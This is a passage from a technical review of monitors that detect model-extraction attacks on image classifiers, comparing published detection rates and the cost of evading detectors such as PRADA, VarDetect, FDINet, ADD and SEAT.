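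These attacks were also more damaging. With 50,000 queries and access to the target's probabilities, the Knockoff copies of the CIFAR-10 model reached about 79% accuracy, roughly twice that of the copies made with altered images.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, ran PRADA on four classifiers, with 500 queries per test.

| Target's task | Benign batches flagged | Papernot caught | Knockoff Nets caught | ActiveThief caught |
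|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36% | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| German road signs | 9% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
| Faces | 6% | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| Skin lesions | 1% | 98% | 28% | 26% |

On the first three tasks, PRADA flagged natural-data attackers about as often as honest clients, or less often. It provided a useful signal only on skin lesions.

In a third test, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, found that PRADA did worse than chance when the attacker sent CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 model, but fairly well (a correct ranking 86% of the time) when the two datasets were swapped. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had found almost exactly the reverse. Different record lengths may explain the disagreement. Either way, PRADA's success against natural queries seems to depend on the particular image datasets used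 rather than on anything attackers have in common.

### Comparing queries with the target's own data

If the spacing of queries no longer reveals the attacker, their subject might. A client who sends pictures of teapots and tractors to a bird classifier is not behaving like a customer. The detectors that followed PRADA therefore compare queries with the target's training data. Mei and colleagues explicitly assume that benign queries resemble the training data more than malicious queries do, and that the target's internal features can capture the difference. These detectors lack PRADA's tolerance of honest clients who send unusual images.

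Atli and colleagues built the first detector aimed specifically at Knockoff Nets. They took a large network already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer, training only the new layer to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the detector on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs. In a separate experiment, they assumed that the detector caught every attack query, and they answered each one with the target's probabilities shuffled at random among the classes.

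| Target's task | Attack queries caught | Benign queries passed | Copy's accuracy, true answers | Copy's accuracy, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech256) | 63% | 56% | 72.7% | 29.6% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 70.9% | 20.1% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 99% | 99% | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| Road signs | 99% | 99% | 94.8% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96% | 96% | 88.2% | 2.9% |

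The detector works well when the target model has a narrow task, but on Caltech256 it is not much better than guessing, because 42% of the Caltech256 categories also appear in ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph of a teapot is an ordinary query for a model that recognises teapots. Atli and colleagues call the Caltech256 version unsuitable for deployment. They also tried three older methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Two of these did better on Caltech256, catching 87% and 88% of attack queries while passing 56% of benign ones, the same share as the detector. When required to pass 95% of benign queries, all three caught only 5% to 13% of attack queries.

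This detector evaluates each query separately, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting queries among accounts. But it also makes errors on individual queries, and an honest user of the bird classifier would get a shuffled answer about 7% of the time.

Several later papers object that the detector trains on samples of the attacker's data, which Pal and colleagues and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues both call unrealistic. The detector did learn from the same collection that the attacker then used, but the objection is weakened by a further test. When Atli and colleagues let the attacker use OpenImages, a different public collection, the results barely changed (93% and 93% for birds, 61% and 59% for Caltech256). The detector had apparently learned what everyday photographs look like. It might still fail against an attacker with a specialised collection, such as pictures of birds that the target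 does not cover, which the paper does not test.

Pooling a client's queries can make a weak detector much more accurate if the queries are independent. If each query were an independent draw with the Caltech256 error rates, 100 queries would produce about 63 flags for an attacker and about 44 for an honest client. A cutoff of 54 flags would catch about 97% of attackers and wrongly flag about 3% of honest clients. With 500 queries, both error rates would fall to around one in 100,000. But an honest client's queries are not independent draws from the target's test set. A client who sends only photographs of household objects, which are common in ImageNet, could produce far more than 44 flags per hundred queries, and pooling would then turn a likely false alarm into a nearly certain one.

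### How VarDetect works

Pal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ActiveThief, built VarDetect to catch synthetic, perturbed and natural queries. They train it with noise in place of attackers' data.

1. The provider makes a spoiled version of every training image x by mixing it with random noise n. The result is τx + (1 − τ)n, where τ sets the proportion, and any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer limit.
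2. The provider trains a variational autoencoder on both sets. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: the encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, here 32, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and training pushes these towards a distribution that the designer has chosen.
3. VarDetect uses two such distributions. Training pushes real images towards a normal distribution centred on 0 in all 32 coordinates, and spoiled images towards one centred on 5.
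4. In use, VarDetect keeps each client's latest 100 queries in a queue. Once the queue is full, each new query pushes out the oldest, and VarDetect measures how far the embeddings of the queue are from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds the threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

Any improper query should land nearer to the spoiled images than to the real ones. Plots of the embeddings for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, show this for all three types of attack.

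The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are as distributions. For sets A and B it is

MMD(A, B) = ‖ (1/|A|) Σ φ(a) − (1/|B|) Σ φ(b) ‖

where φ turns each embedding into a much longer list of features. Without φ, the formula would only compare the two averages, and a tight cluster and a wide one with the same centre would look identical. With a suitable φ, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

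Nobody has to compute φ itself. Squaring the formula leaves only products of the form φ(z)·φ(z′), and a simple function K, called a kernel, gives their values directly:

MMD² = average of K(a, a′) + average of K(b, b′) − 2 × average of K(a, b)

K(z, z′) = Σ exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), summed over σ = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20

The kernel measures how similar two embeddings are, from close to 0 for distant ones to 5 for identical ones. Its five values of σ make it sensitive to both small and large gaps. The first two averages measure how tightly each set clusters, and the third measures how similar the sets are.

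Under these definitions, the MMD can never exceed √10, or about 3.16. If every query landed exactly on the centre for spoiled images and every training image on the centre for real ones, the squared distance between the two centres would be 32 × 5² = 800, K(a, b) would be about 0.56, and the MMD would be about 2.98. To save time, VarDetect draws 20 embeddings from each set, computes the MMD, and averages the result over 100 draws. Two random samples of 20 never match perfectly, so even an ideal customer scores a little above zero.

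### VarDetect's replay results

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, German road signs, and house numbers from Google Street View. They simulated two kinds of benign client, one that sent ordinary test images and one that sent images from classes absent from the target's training data, such as unfamiliar road signs. A real customer might easily send such images.

With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect correctly raised alarms for synthetic, perturbed and natural queries on all three datasets, and raised none for either benign client. Halving the threshold to 0.25 made it also flag the benign client with unfamiliar classes on the clothing and road-sign datasets, and at 1.0 it missed the natural-data attacker on the road-sign and house-number datasets. The tests give no false-positive rate, because each result records only whether one type of client triggered an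 alarm.

Pal and colleagues next blocked each attacker at the first alarm, trained a substitute on the answers obtained by then, and compared it with the substitute from an unhindered attack of 100,000 queries. The paper's text gives the threshold as the stricter 0.25, but a caption in the appendix gives 0.5. The table shows how the substitute's accuracy changed.

| Target | Synthetic queries | Perturbed queries | Natural queries |
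|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25% → 8% | 85% → 76% | 81% → 12% |
| German road signs | 69% → 5% | 90% → 54% | 84% → 7% |
| House numbers | 51% → 15% | 71% → 41% | 82% → 16% |

(The natural-data figures without a defence come from the paper's appendix. Its main table prints higher numbers in their place, which match the appendix's scores for transfer.)

Natural-data attacks fail, reaching only 12% accuracy on clothing, which is barely better than guessing among its ten classes. Perturbed-data attacks keep much of their accuracy and lose only nine points on clothing, probably because these attackers start with some genuine images of the right kind, which VarDetect does not flag. By the time the queue holds enough altered images to trigger an alarm, the attacker already has a usable training set. PRADA had the same weakness against careful attackers on digits.

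The results are worse for a provider worried about adversarial examples. On clothing images, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target fell only from 69% to 63% for the perturbed-data attacker. For the natural-data attacker it fell from 81% to 56%, even though the copied model used to make those examples could hardly classify anything. Alterations that strong probably fool the target whichever model produced them. If so, these transfer scores are a poor measure of what the monitor prevented.

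Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested VarDetect independently and supplied the missing false-positive rates. They set its threshold above the score of every benign sequence in a calibration set, which kept false positives at 0.15% or less. With its normal queue of 100 queries, VarDetect caught every attacker who altered images but only 0.7% to 17% of Knockoff attackers. With a queue of 500, it caught 74% to 100% of Knockoff attackers. VarDetect can therefore detect natural-data attacks with few false alarms, but it needs a longer queue than its design uses.

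### HODA, FDINet and ADD

Three other detectors also compare a client's queries with the training data, but they don't use an autoencoder because the target model has already learned useful features.

HODA, by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the target model. The provider saves copies of the model at several points during training, 5 or 11 in the versions tested, and runs each query through all of them. The query's hardness is the point from which the predicted label stops changing. A clear picture of a truck gets its final label early. An image unlike anything in the training data tends to keep changing label until late, since the model has little basis for any answer. HODA counts how many of a client's queries fall at each level of hardness, computes 1 minus the correlation between these counts and those for normal data, and flags the client as an attacker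 if the result is above a threshold. It stores only 5 or 11 whole numbers per client, but every query requires 5 or 11 predictions instead of one.

With 11 saved models and 100 queries, HODA caught all the simulated attackers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whether they altered images or sent natural ones, with 0.02% false positives. It also caught every attacker who sent ImageNet photographs to a Caltech256 classifier, where Atli and colleagues' single-query detector had failed. The false-positive rate is less reliable because, for CIFAR-10, all 10,000 benign users were random samples from the same 6,000 of the target's own test images, so the test covered only one kind of user.

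FDINet, by Yao and colleagues, measures how far a query's features in the target network are from those of typical training images. For each class, the provider picks 20 to 100 training images, called anchors, that the model classifies with high confidence. FDINet compares the query's features with those of each anchor in the predicted class, at five depths in the network. A small classifier uses these distances to predict whether the query is part of an attack, and FDINet averages the predictions over a batch. With batches of 500 queries, it caught between 80% and 100% of Knockoff and ActiveThief batches on the four tasks in the earlier table, with no false positives.

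Yao and colleagues describe the defender as having no knowledge of how attackers select samples, but their small classifier needs examples of bad queries to learn from. In three of the four tasks, those examples were different images from the attacker's but came from the same collection. Others had criticised Atli and colleagues for the same arrangement. In the fourth task, faces, the detector and the attacker used different collections, and FDINet still caught 93% of both attacks, so sharing a collection may not have mattered much.

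ADD, by Mei and colleagues, needs no examples of attacks. The provider records the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (the spread and correlations) of the target's internal features for each class of training image. ADD keeps a window of each account's recent queries, groups them by predicted class, and computes for each class c

d = ‖μ_train − μ_account‖² + tr[Σ_train + Σ_account − 2(Σ_train Σ_account)^½]

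where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The account's score is the average of d over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each. Grouping by class protects a customer who only sends three of the ten digits. Compared with all the training data at once, such a customer would look abnormal, and in tests a version of ADD without the grouping did poorly on such customers.

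Unlike most other evaluations, Mei and colleagues' tests of ADD used benign data from new sources as well as from the target's test set. They set the threshold to let 95% of benign traffic through. When the honest clients of a digit classifier sent postal digits, 8% of the attacker's traffic, which consisted of pictures of clothing, also passed. When the honest clients sent test images from the target's own collection, the figure was 0%. For a CIFAR-10 model whose honest clients used another photograph collection, it was 1%. These are good results for such a difficult task, but the threshold also stops 5% of benign traffic, which would be unacceptable to a provider with 100,000 mostly honest accounts.

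### Random answers and computing puzzles

A provider that doesn't trust an alarm enough to suspend an account can respond more mildly. D-ADD, a defense by Mei and colleagues, answers each query with a random label while the account's ADD score is above the threshold. It reduced the accuracy of the Knockoff copy of a CIFAR-10 model from 87.1% to 10.3%, and that of a model for 17 kinds of flower from 82.4% to 5.9%. Both results are about the accuracy of random guessing. Two attacks with synthetic queries did no better.

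Mei and colleagues report that the target lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on benign queries that resembled its own data. That figure doesn't cover honest clients whose queries come from postal digits or other unfamiliar sources, whom ADD is more likely to flag. Random labels would harm these clients without their knowledge, as would the misleading answers suggested for PRADA.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving suspicious clients correct answers but making them wait. Before reading a prediction, the client's computer must solve a puzzle by finding a string that, when added to the server's challenge, gives a hash (a scrambled digest of the text) beginning with k zero bits. This takes about 2^k attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with one calculation.

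The server sets k according to how much the client has probably learned. To estimate this, the provider trains up to 250 separate models, called teachers, on the training data and has them vote on each query. It then uses differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer reveals about the data behind it, to score the query. The more the teachers disagree, the more the answer can reveal about particular training examples, and the more the query adds to the client's running total. The server compares that total with what an ordinary client would have accumulated after the same number of queries, and the puzzle time grows exponentially with the gap.

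For a classifier of handwritten digits, the results were as follows.

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Knockoff Nets, ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Papernot | 10,000 | 74 s | 91 s | 81.4% |
| Attack with synthetic queries | 2,000,000 | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
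| Attack with unlabelled digits | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |

The Knockoff attacker has to wait almost 300 times as long, while the ordinary user hardly notices a delay. But 21,283 seconds is only about six hours of computing, which would not deter anyone who wanted a valuable model. A Knockoff attack of 30,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 model took about a day. The Papernot attacker is less affected, as with VarDetect, because the teachers still recognise slightly altered digits.

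Puzzles are attractive because a mistake does little damage. An honest client with unusual images would probably face long waits, since teacher models disagree about unfamiliar inputs whoever sends them. But the answers would still be right, and the client would know that something was delaying them.

### What replays can establish

Every result above comes from replaying attacks that existed before the detector did. Failures in such tests are more informative than successes. PRADA's near-zero detection rates for Knockoff Nets show that it fails for those models and settings, even against attackers who don't know it exists. HODA catches every Knockoff attacker, but that result holds only while attackers send images as unlike the target's training data as those in the test. VarDetect, FDINet and ADD also simulate attackers who know the detector, evidently to address this problem.

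Another weakness of replays is that the honest clients nearly always send images from the target's own collection while the attacker sends images from another, so a detector can score well just by telling the two collections apart. Atli and colleagues point out that many benchmark collections have recognisable characteristics. Real customers do not draw their images from the provider's test set. When researchers gave honest clients data from elsewhere, as with VarDetect's unfamiliar classes and ADD's postal digits, the detectors were noticeably worse at separating those clients from attackers.

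These replays mostly leave out attackers who have plenty of unlabelled images like the target's training data. Mei and colleagues exclude them, arguing that someone with enough of this data has no need to steal a model. That is doubtful, because these attackers still lack the labels. Dziedzic and colleagues tested one who used 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabelled images to copy a CIFAR-10 model to 91.7% accuracy, against the target's 95.6%. The puzzles lengthened the attack from 132 seconds to 163. Atli and colleagues expect every detector of this family to fail against such attackers, because it flags queries that differ from the target's data, and theirs do not.

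## Tests against simulated attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can dilute the attack with cover queries, alter the attack queries, or spread them over more accounts. Researchers have simulated all three methods against image classifiers. In most tests, the attacker could evade detection by sending several times as many queries. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the resources the researchers gave the attacker, especially the number of suitable images.

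### Cover queries against PRADA

PRADA raises an alarm when the distances between a client's queries no longer follow a bell curve. An attacker can try to restore the curve by adding queries that only fill its gaps. Juuti and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the algorithm and the threshold, and worked out how many of these extra queries each attack would need.

| Target | Attack | Attack queries | Cover queries | Total as a multiple of the attack |
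|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 9.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 4.0 |
| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 9.0 |
| Road signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 7.2 |
| Road signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 4.0 |
| Road signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 11.0 |
| Road signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 7.0 |

The paper reports these costs as overheads of 300% to 1,000%, counting only the added queries. It calls them an estimated lower bound because the researchers inserted suitable distances into PRADA's list instead of building actual cover queries. A real attacker would have to find an image that lies at the right distance from the nearest stored query and that the target also assigns to the right class.

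Images of random noise, and real images with noise added, formed a second hump in the distribution of query distances instead of filling the gaps. Keeping their distances close to the average did not help. Checking each candidate against the detector's threshold before sending it worked for about 50 queries, but then the attacker had to search through thousands of candidates to find one that passed.

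These failures show that building cover queries takes some work, but the researchers tried only simple methods, so a determined attacker might still succeed. The lower bound also applies only to an attacker who adds other queries without changing the attack queries.

At the price Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon in 2016, about a cent per hundred queries, 14,274 cover queries would cost about $1.50. A daily query limit would probably hinder the attacker more than the cost.

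### Diluting the attack with ordinary images

VarDetect compares a client's latest 100 queries with the target's training data, so an attacker can try to keep most of the queue harmless. Pal and colleagues simulated attackers who know about the queue and own some images like the training data. In every 100 queries, these attackers sent 5, 15 or 25 attack queries and filled the rest with ordinary images. (An account shared by many people, one of them an attacker, would produce similar traffic.)

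With a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught the attackers when 15% of their queries were attack queries, except for the one who sent natural images to the road-sign model, who was caught at 25%. On the clothing dataset, attackers escaped at 5%, when only one in 20 of their queries was useful to them.

Pal and colleagues say that an attacker must send 4 to 6.67 times as many queries to escape VarDetect. Those figures are 1/0.25 and 1/0.15, so they correspond to dilutions at which VarDetect still caught attackers. Escaping on the clothing dataset must take between 6.7 and 20 times the original number of queries. For natural images sent to the road-sign model, it takes between 4 and 6.7 times.

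Dilution works because the MMD compares an average over the queue with an average over the training images. If a share p of the queue comes from the attack and the rest resembles the training images, then, apart from sampling noise,

MMD(diluted queue) ≈ p × MMD(attack queries alone)

In the replay tests, the undiluted clothing attackers scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Diluting their queries enough to bring the score down to a threshold of 0.25 would take 6 to 10 times as many queries, compared with 3 to 5 times as many for a threshold of 0.5. But VarDetect stopped flagging honest clients with unfamiliar kinds of clothing or road sign at the 0.5 threshold, so a provider that wants to force attackers to send more queries has to accept more false alarms.

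(The paper's appendix gives the threshold in the dilution test as 0.5. The main text's 0.25 is more plausible, because even an attack with a nearly ideal score of 2.98 would come to only about 0.45 at 15%.)

FDINet scores a batch by the share of queries that its classifier flags, so adding benign queries lowers the score proportionally. Yao and colleagues gave their attackers the algorithm and the threshold. The attackers added benign images to batches of 50, raising their share in steps of 10%, until the batch escaped detection. An attack of 50,000 queries then needed between 75,025 and 240,634 additional benign queries. Knockoff Nets against the skin-lesion model needed the fewest, and an attack with generated images against the face model needed the most.

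An attacker might struggle to find enough benign images. Against the CIFAR-10 model, the six attacks needed between 77,732 and 163,709 of them, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the attacker would have to send many of them more than once. FDINet would not detect the repeats, because it analyzes each query's features separately, but a simple check for duplicates would.

### What the cover queries are worth

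The target answers cover queries too, and a correct label for a relevant image helps the attacker more than a label for an unrelated photograph. Both dilution tests count cover queries only as overhead and leave out any benefit from their labels.

*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this. It tests a newer version of ADD, which first moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes, so that harmless differences in background or resolution count for less. As before, the defence returns random labels to any account whose score is too high. The simulated attacker mixed a few suitable images evenly into a Knockoff attack. The researchers trained one copy on all the answers and another on correct answers to the suitable images alone. The table shows the copies' accuracy in six of the ten settings.

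| Target | Suitable images | All answers, no defence | All answers, with defence | Suitable images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 600 | 98.7% | 10.8% | 91.9% |
| Clothing | 600 | 81.0% | 13.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.4% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| Flowers | 500 | 85.9% | 12.4% | 51.8% |

Mei and colleagues count the defence as robust if the attacker would have done better without the unrelated photographs, and by that standard it passed in all ten settings. But an attacker who sends only 600 real digits looks like an honest customer to ADD, and can use the answers to train a copy with roughly the 91.9% accuracy shown in the last column.

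Mei and colleagues tested ADD only against light mixing. They assume that attackers own few suitable images, so they kept the number of these below 10% of the number of unrelated ones, and below 1% for digits and clothing. ADD's window for digits holds 16 queries, so at that rate most windows contain no suitable images and the attack hardly differs from an undiluted one. VarDetect was tested against attackers who used 75% to 95% cover, but ADD was not tested against anything comparable.

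They do give a useful argument for short windows. Suppose a window passes if at least a tenth of its queries look benign, and the attacker has 500 benign-looking images and uses each of them once. With windows of 5 queries, each of these images gets one window through, for a total of 2,500 queries. With windows of 10 or more, up to 5,000 queries get through. A short window therefore limits how many queries each image can hide, but it also gives the monitor less data to judge.

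An attacker with only a few suitable images could make more queries by sending slightly altered copies of them. Mei and colleagues expect this to be detectable because it would produce an unusual number of very similar features, but they did not test this.

### Altering the queries

Some attackers can avoid PRADA's alarm without adding any queries. Juuti and colleagues observed that attacks that shift pixels can escape detection if the shift is the right size, but warned that a shift chosen for evasion might produce a worse copy. In their road-sign experiments, when T-RND shifted pixels by a tenth of their range, its copy agreed with the target on 50.8% of test images, and targeted transfer was 76.3%. When it shifted them by a quarter of their range, which PRADA missed at its lower thresholds, agreement fell to 47.6% and targeted transfer rose to 84.8%.

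The larger shift therefore lowered agreement by three points but produced better adversarial examples. On road signs, T-RND needed the 19,986 cover queries shown in the table only at a threshold of 0.94, and it needed none at the lower thresholds.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect against a much better informed attacker, who had the encoder's parameters and knew where it placed real and spoiled images. This attacker changed each query's pixels step by step to move its embedding towards the centre of the region for real images. The researchers tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 1 and up to 5,000 steps, on a model for MNIST digits. VarDetect detected the altered queries every time.

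This is weak evidence that VarDetect withstands such attackers. The researchers report no limit on the total change to an image, and 5,000 steps of 0.001 are enough to take any pixel from black to white. The attack could therefore have turned any query into a genuine digit, which VarDetect accepts, so the search must have failed to find images that pass. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack succeeds when it may change the input without limit. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

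The attack used a single optimisation method, which moves every pixel by the same amount at each step. Its goal was also slightly wrong, because VarDetect's alarm depends on how a whole queue of embeddings is distributed, and a queue with every embedding at the centre would not match the training data either. A stronger test would try several methods from several starting points and optimise directly for a low MMD. It would also train a copy on the altered queries, since an evasion is useful only if the copy can still learn from the answers.

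Yao and colleagues tested FDINet against an attacker who knows less. This attacker has a small batch of the target's training images and a publicly available network, but not the target's own parameters. The attacker uses what the paper calls feature correction, changing each query, within a fixed limit, so that the public network's features for it resemble those of a training image. Feature correction made little difference to attacks that used perturbed or generated images, but it sometimes helped those that used natural ones. The table shows the share of attack batches that FDINet caught. The baseline is its earlier results for batches of 50, and the two figures after correction are for different public networks.

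| Target | Knockoff Nets | Knockoff, corrected | ActiveThief | ActiveThief, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 51%, 32% | 82% | 64%, 43% |
| Road signs | 100% | 100%, 100% | 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Faces | 84% | 87%, 87% | 97% | 96%, 82% |
| Skin lesions | 89% | 56%, 64% | 90% | 76%, 80% |

For CIFAR-10 the drop is large, and the attacker achieved it without sending additional queries, although Yao and colleagues describe the drop as slight. They suggest that the natural images overlapped with the target's training data, which would make the images easier to disguise.

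FDINet could still stop the corrected attack. An attack of 50,000 queries fills 1,000 batches, and at a detection rate of 32%, about 320 of them would raise an alarm. An honest client with the same traffic would raise about 28 alarms at that test's false-positive rate of 2.8%. A provider could tell the two apart by counting alarms over time, but closing accounts at the first alarm would probably shut out both. The paper does not report how good a copy the corrected queries produce.

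### SEAT and near-duplicate queries

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) presents a monitor designed to handle altered queries. Like PRADA, the monitor compares a client's queries with each other, but it uses their embeddings instead of raw pixels. According to Zhao and colleagues, it assumes that extraction queries resemble one another in a different pattern from benign ones. Attacks that keep altering a few images, such as Papernot's, send many near-duplicates.

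A small, well-chosen change to an image can move an ordinary encoder's embedding of it so far that two near-duplicates could appear unrelated. SEAT therefore uses adversarial training. It searches for the small change that moves an image's embedding furthest, then trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of the original and altered images close together. After enough training, an attacker needs a much larger change to make two versions look different to the encoder.

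SEAT closes an account when too many of its queries are similar to one another. One similar pair is not enough, since honest customers sometimes send the same picture twice. The attacker can make the queries more varied, which may make them less useful, or continue from a new account after each closure.

Zhang and colleagues tested SEAT against existing attacks and new ones adapted to it. They report that SEAT makes extraction 3.8 to 16 times as expensive, even for the adaptive attackers. Cost is a sensible measure for a defence that closes accounts, because an attacker who can keep opening them will eventually collect enough answers. The provider's protection therefore depends on how much money and effort it takes to open each new account.

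Wagner had earlier co-written *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which proposed a related monitor for attackers who build adversarial examples by querying the target directly instead of training a copy. Juuti and colleagues calculated that one such method needs several thousand queries per example on digits and several hundred on road signs. Most of these queries are tiny variations on one image, so a similarity check is well suited to detecting them. The 2019 paper also introduced an adaptive attack called query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query to disguise it, then infers the answer to the original from the answers to the altered versions. The paper reports that its monitor remained secure against this attack.

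SEAT is likely to be weak against model extraction attacks that use natural data, because a large collection of unrelated photographs need not contain near-duplicates. Yao and colleagues tested their own version of SEAT on known attacks that were not adapted to evade it. The table gives the share of 500-query batches flagged.

| Target | Honest clients | Papernot | T-RND | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | Two attacks with generated images |
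|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 91% | 90% | 55% | 45% | 75%, 77% |
| Road signs | 4% | 74% | 77% | 65% | 55% | 89%, 85% |
| Faces | 0% | 89% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 79%, 90% |
| Skin lesions | 2% | 69% | 73% | 62% | 63% | 81%, 87% |

SEAT flagged perturbed and generated queries more often than natural ones on every task, and on faces it missed the natural-data attackers completely. With batches of 50, it never flagged more than 43% of any attack's batches. The researchers who ran these tests were proposing a rival detector, and they scored single batches, whereas SEAT assesses an account over a longer period. An attacker whose batches are flagged half the time would soon lose the account. But SEAT's failure to detect natural-data attacks on faces suggests that the cost increase of 3.8 to 16 times may not hold for every attacker who has suitable photographs.

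Like PRADA, SEAT would probably also raise false alarms on honest clients who send several shots of the same object.

### Spreading the attack over many accounts

Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can circumvent PRADA. PRADA tests an account only after it has recorded more than 100 distances, so an attacker could split the 1,600-query Papernot attack across 16 accounts without PRADA testing any of them. This seems easier than sending 14,274 cover queries.

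ADD reacts much sooner because its window holds only 16 or 32 queries. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that splitting queries among accounts is a threat but estimate that an attacker would need thousands of accounts. They base the estimate on 6 million queries for Knockoff Nets, although their own successful Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10 needed only 50,000.

ADD fills each new account's window with training images so that honest new clients don't trigger an alarm. After 16 queries, the client's own images have replaced them all. If each account yields at most 16 correct answers before the alarm, an attack of 50,000 queries needs at least 3,125 accounts, and one of 6 million needs at least 375,000. The estimate of "thousands" is therefore about right for the smaller attack. However, an attacker with 600 real images of digits still needs only one account.

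#### FDINet's search for colluding accounts

Yao and colleagues tried to identify colluding accounts by comparing them with each other. They had noticed that queries from the same kind of attack produce similar feature distances. FDINet first sets aside the clients that look benign. For each remaining pair of clients, u and v, it then computes

t = (x̄_u − x̄_v) / (s_p √(1/n_u + 1/n_v))

where x̄ is a client's average feature distance, n is the number of values, and s_p measures their spread. This is the standard statistical test for a difference between two averages. If the difference is small enough to be chance (a p-value above 0.05), FDINet concludes that the two clients are colluding.

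In the experiment, 100 clients each sent 50,000 queries, and between 2 and 20 of them ran the same attack together. FDINet judged pairs of clients correctly more than 91% of the time for every attack.

It is hard to tell how good this score is. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and even with 20 colluders, only 190 of those pairs are colluding, so a detector that never reported collusion would be right about 96% of the time. The paper's formula could also mean that the score covers only colluding pairs, in which case a detector that always reported collusion would score 100%. Either way, judging the score also requires the share of colluding pairs that FDINet found or the share of innocent pairs that it wrongly linked.

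The experiment also doesn't test the main advantage of collusion, which is that each account can send few queries. Every account in the experiment sent as many queries as a complete attack. With 500 queries per account instead of 50,000, the same difference between two clients would give a value of t only a tenth as large. The test would then find fewer differences, and FDINet would treat more unrelated pairs as colluders.

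FDINet also had difficulty distinguishing Knockoff attackers from ActiveThief attackers who used the same photo collection. It apparently links accounts that draw images from the same source, and two strangers can use the same source. Such a link could help an investigator decide which accounts to examine together, but it doesn't show that one person controls them.

#### Giving each account different answers

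A provider can also make the answers from different accounts hard to combine. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Bucks for Buckets*, or B4B, a defence for services that sell embeddings instead of class labels. Customers typically use the embeddings to train a small classifier for one task.

B4B estimates how much of the space of possible embeddings a client's queries have covered. Someone working on one task usually covers a small part, much less than someone trying to copy the whole encoder. As coverage grows, B4B makes the returned embeddings less useful. It also transforms the embeddings differently for each user, to stop attackers from keeping coverage low by using many accounts.

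An honest customer loses little, because the transformation stays the same across queries and a classifier can learn from the transformed embeddings. An attacker who pools two accounts gets two incompatible sets of embeddings. The attacker can try to work out the conversion between them by sending the same inputs from both accounts, but this uses up queries that could have gone to new inputs.

B4B can change the form of an embedding without losing its meaning, because the individual coordinates mean nothing to the customer. A classifier's labels have to be the same for everyone, so a picture of a stop sign must always come back as "stop sign". B4B therefore offers no direct remedy for the models that PRADA, VarDetect, FDINet and ADD protect.

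### Comparing the costs

The published cost figures look comparable, but they count different things.

| Monitor | Reported cost of evasion | What the figure counts | Total queries per original query |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | +300% to +1,000% | Added queries only | 4 to 11 |
| VarDetect | 4 to 6.67 times | All queries, at dilutions where VarDetect still caught attackers | 6.7 to 20 on clothing; 4 to 6.7 for natural images on road signs |
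| FDINet | +250% to +581% | All queries, despite the plus sign | 2.5 to 5.8 |
| SEAT | 3.8 to 16 times | Cost of extraction when the provider closes accounts | Not directly comparable |
| ADD | Thousands of accounts | Accounts | Not applicable |

FDINet's figures need correcting before they can be compared with PRADA's. Yao and colleagues report the total number of queries as a percentage of the original 50,000, but add a plus sign, which makes the total look like an increase. They therefore list an attack that needs 75,025 additional cover queries as +250%, although the increase is 150%.

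Converting the figures to total queries doesn't rank the monitors either. PRADA's range is higher than FDINet's, but it covers only attacks with synthetic or perturbed queries, and PRADA's test represented cover queries only as numbers. FDINet's range includes attackers who send natural images, and PRADA misses most of these attackers even when they send no cover queries. The monitors also ran at different false-positive rates, and a provider can make dilution take more queries against any of them by tolerating more false alarms.

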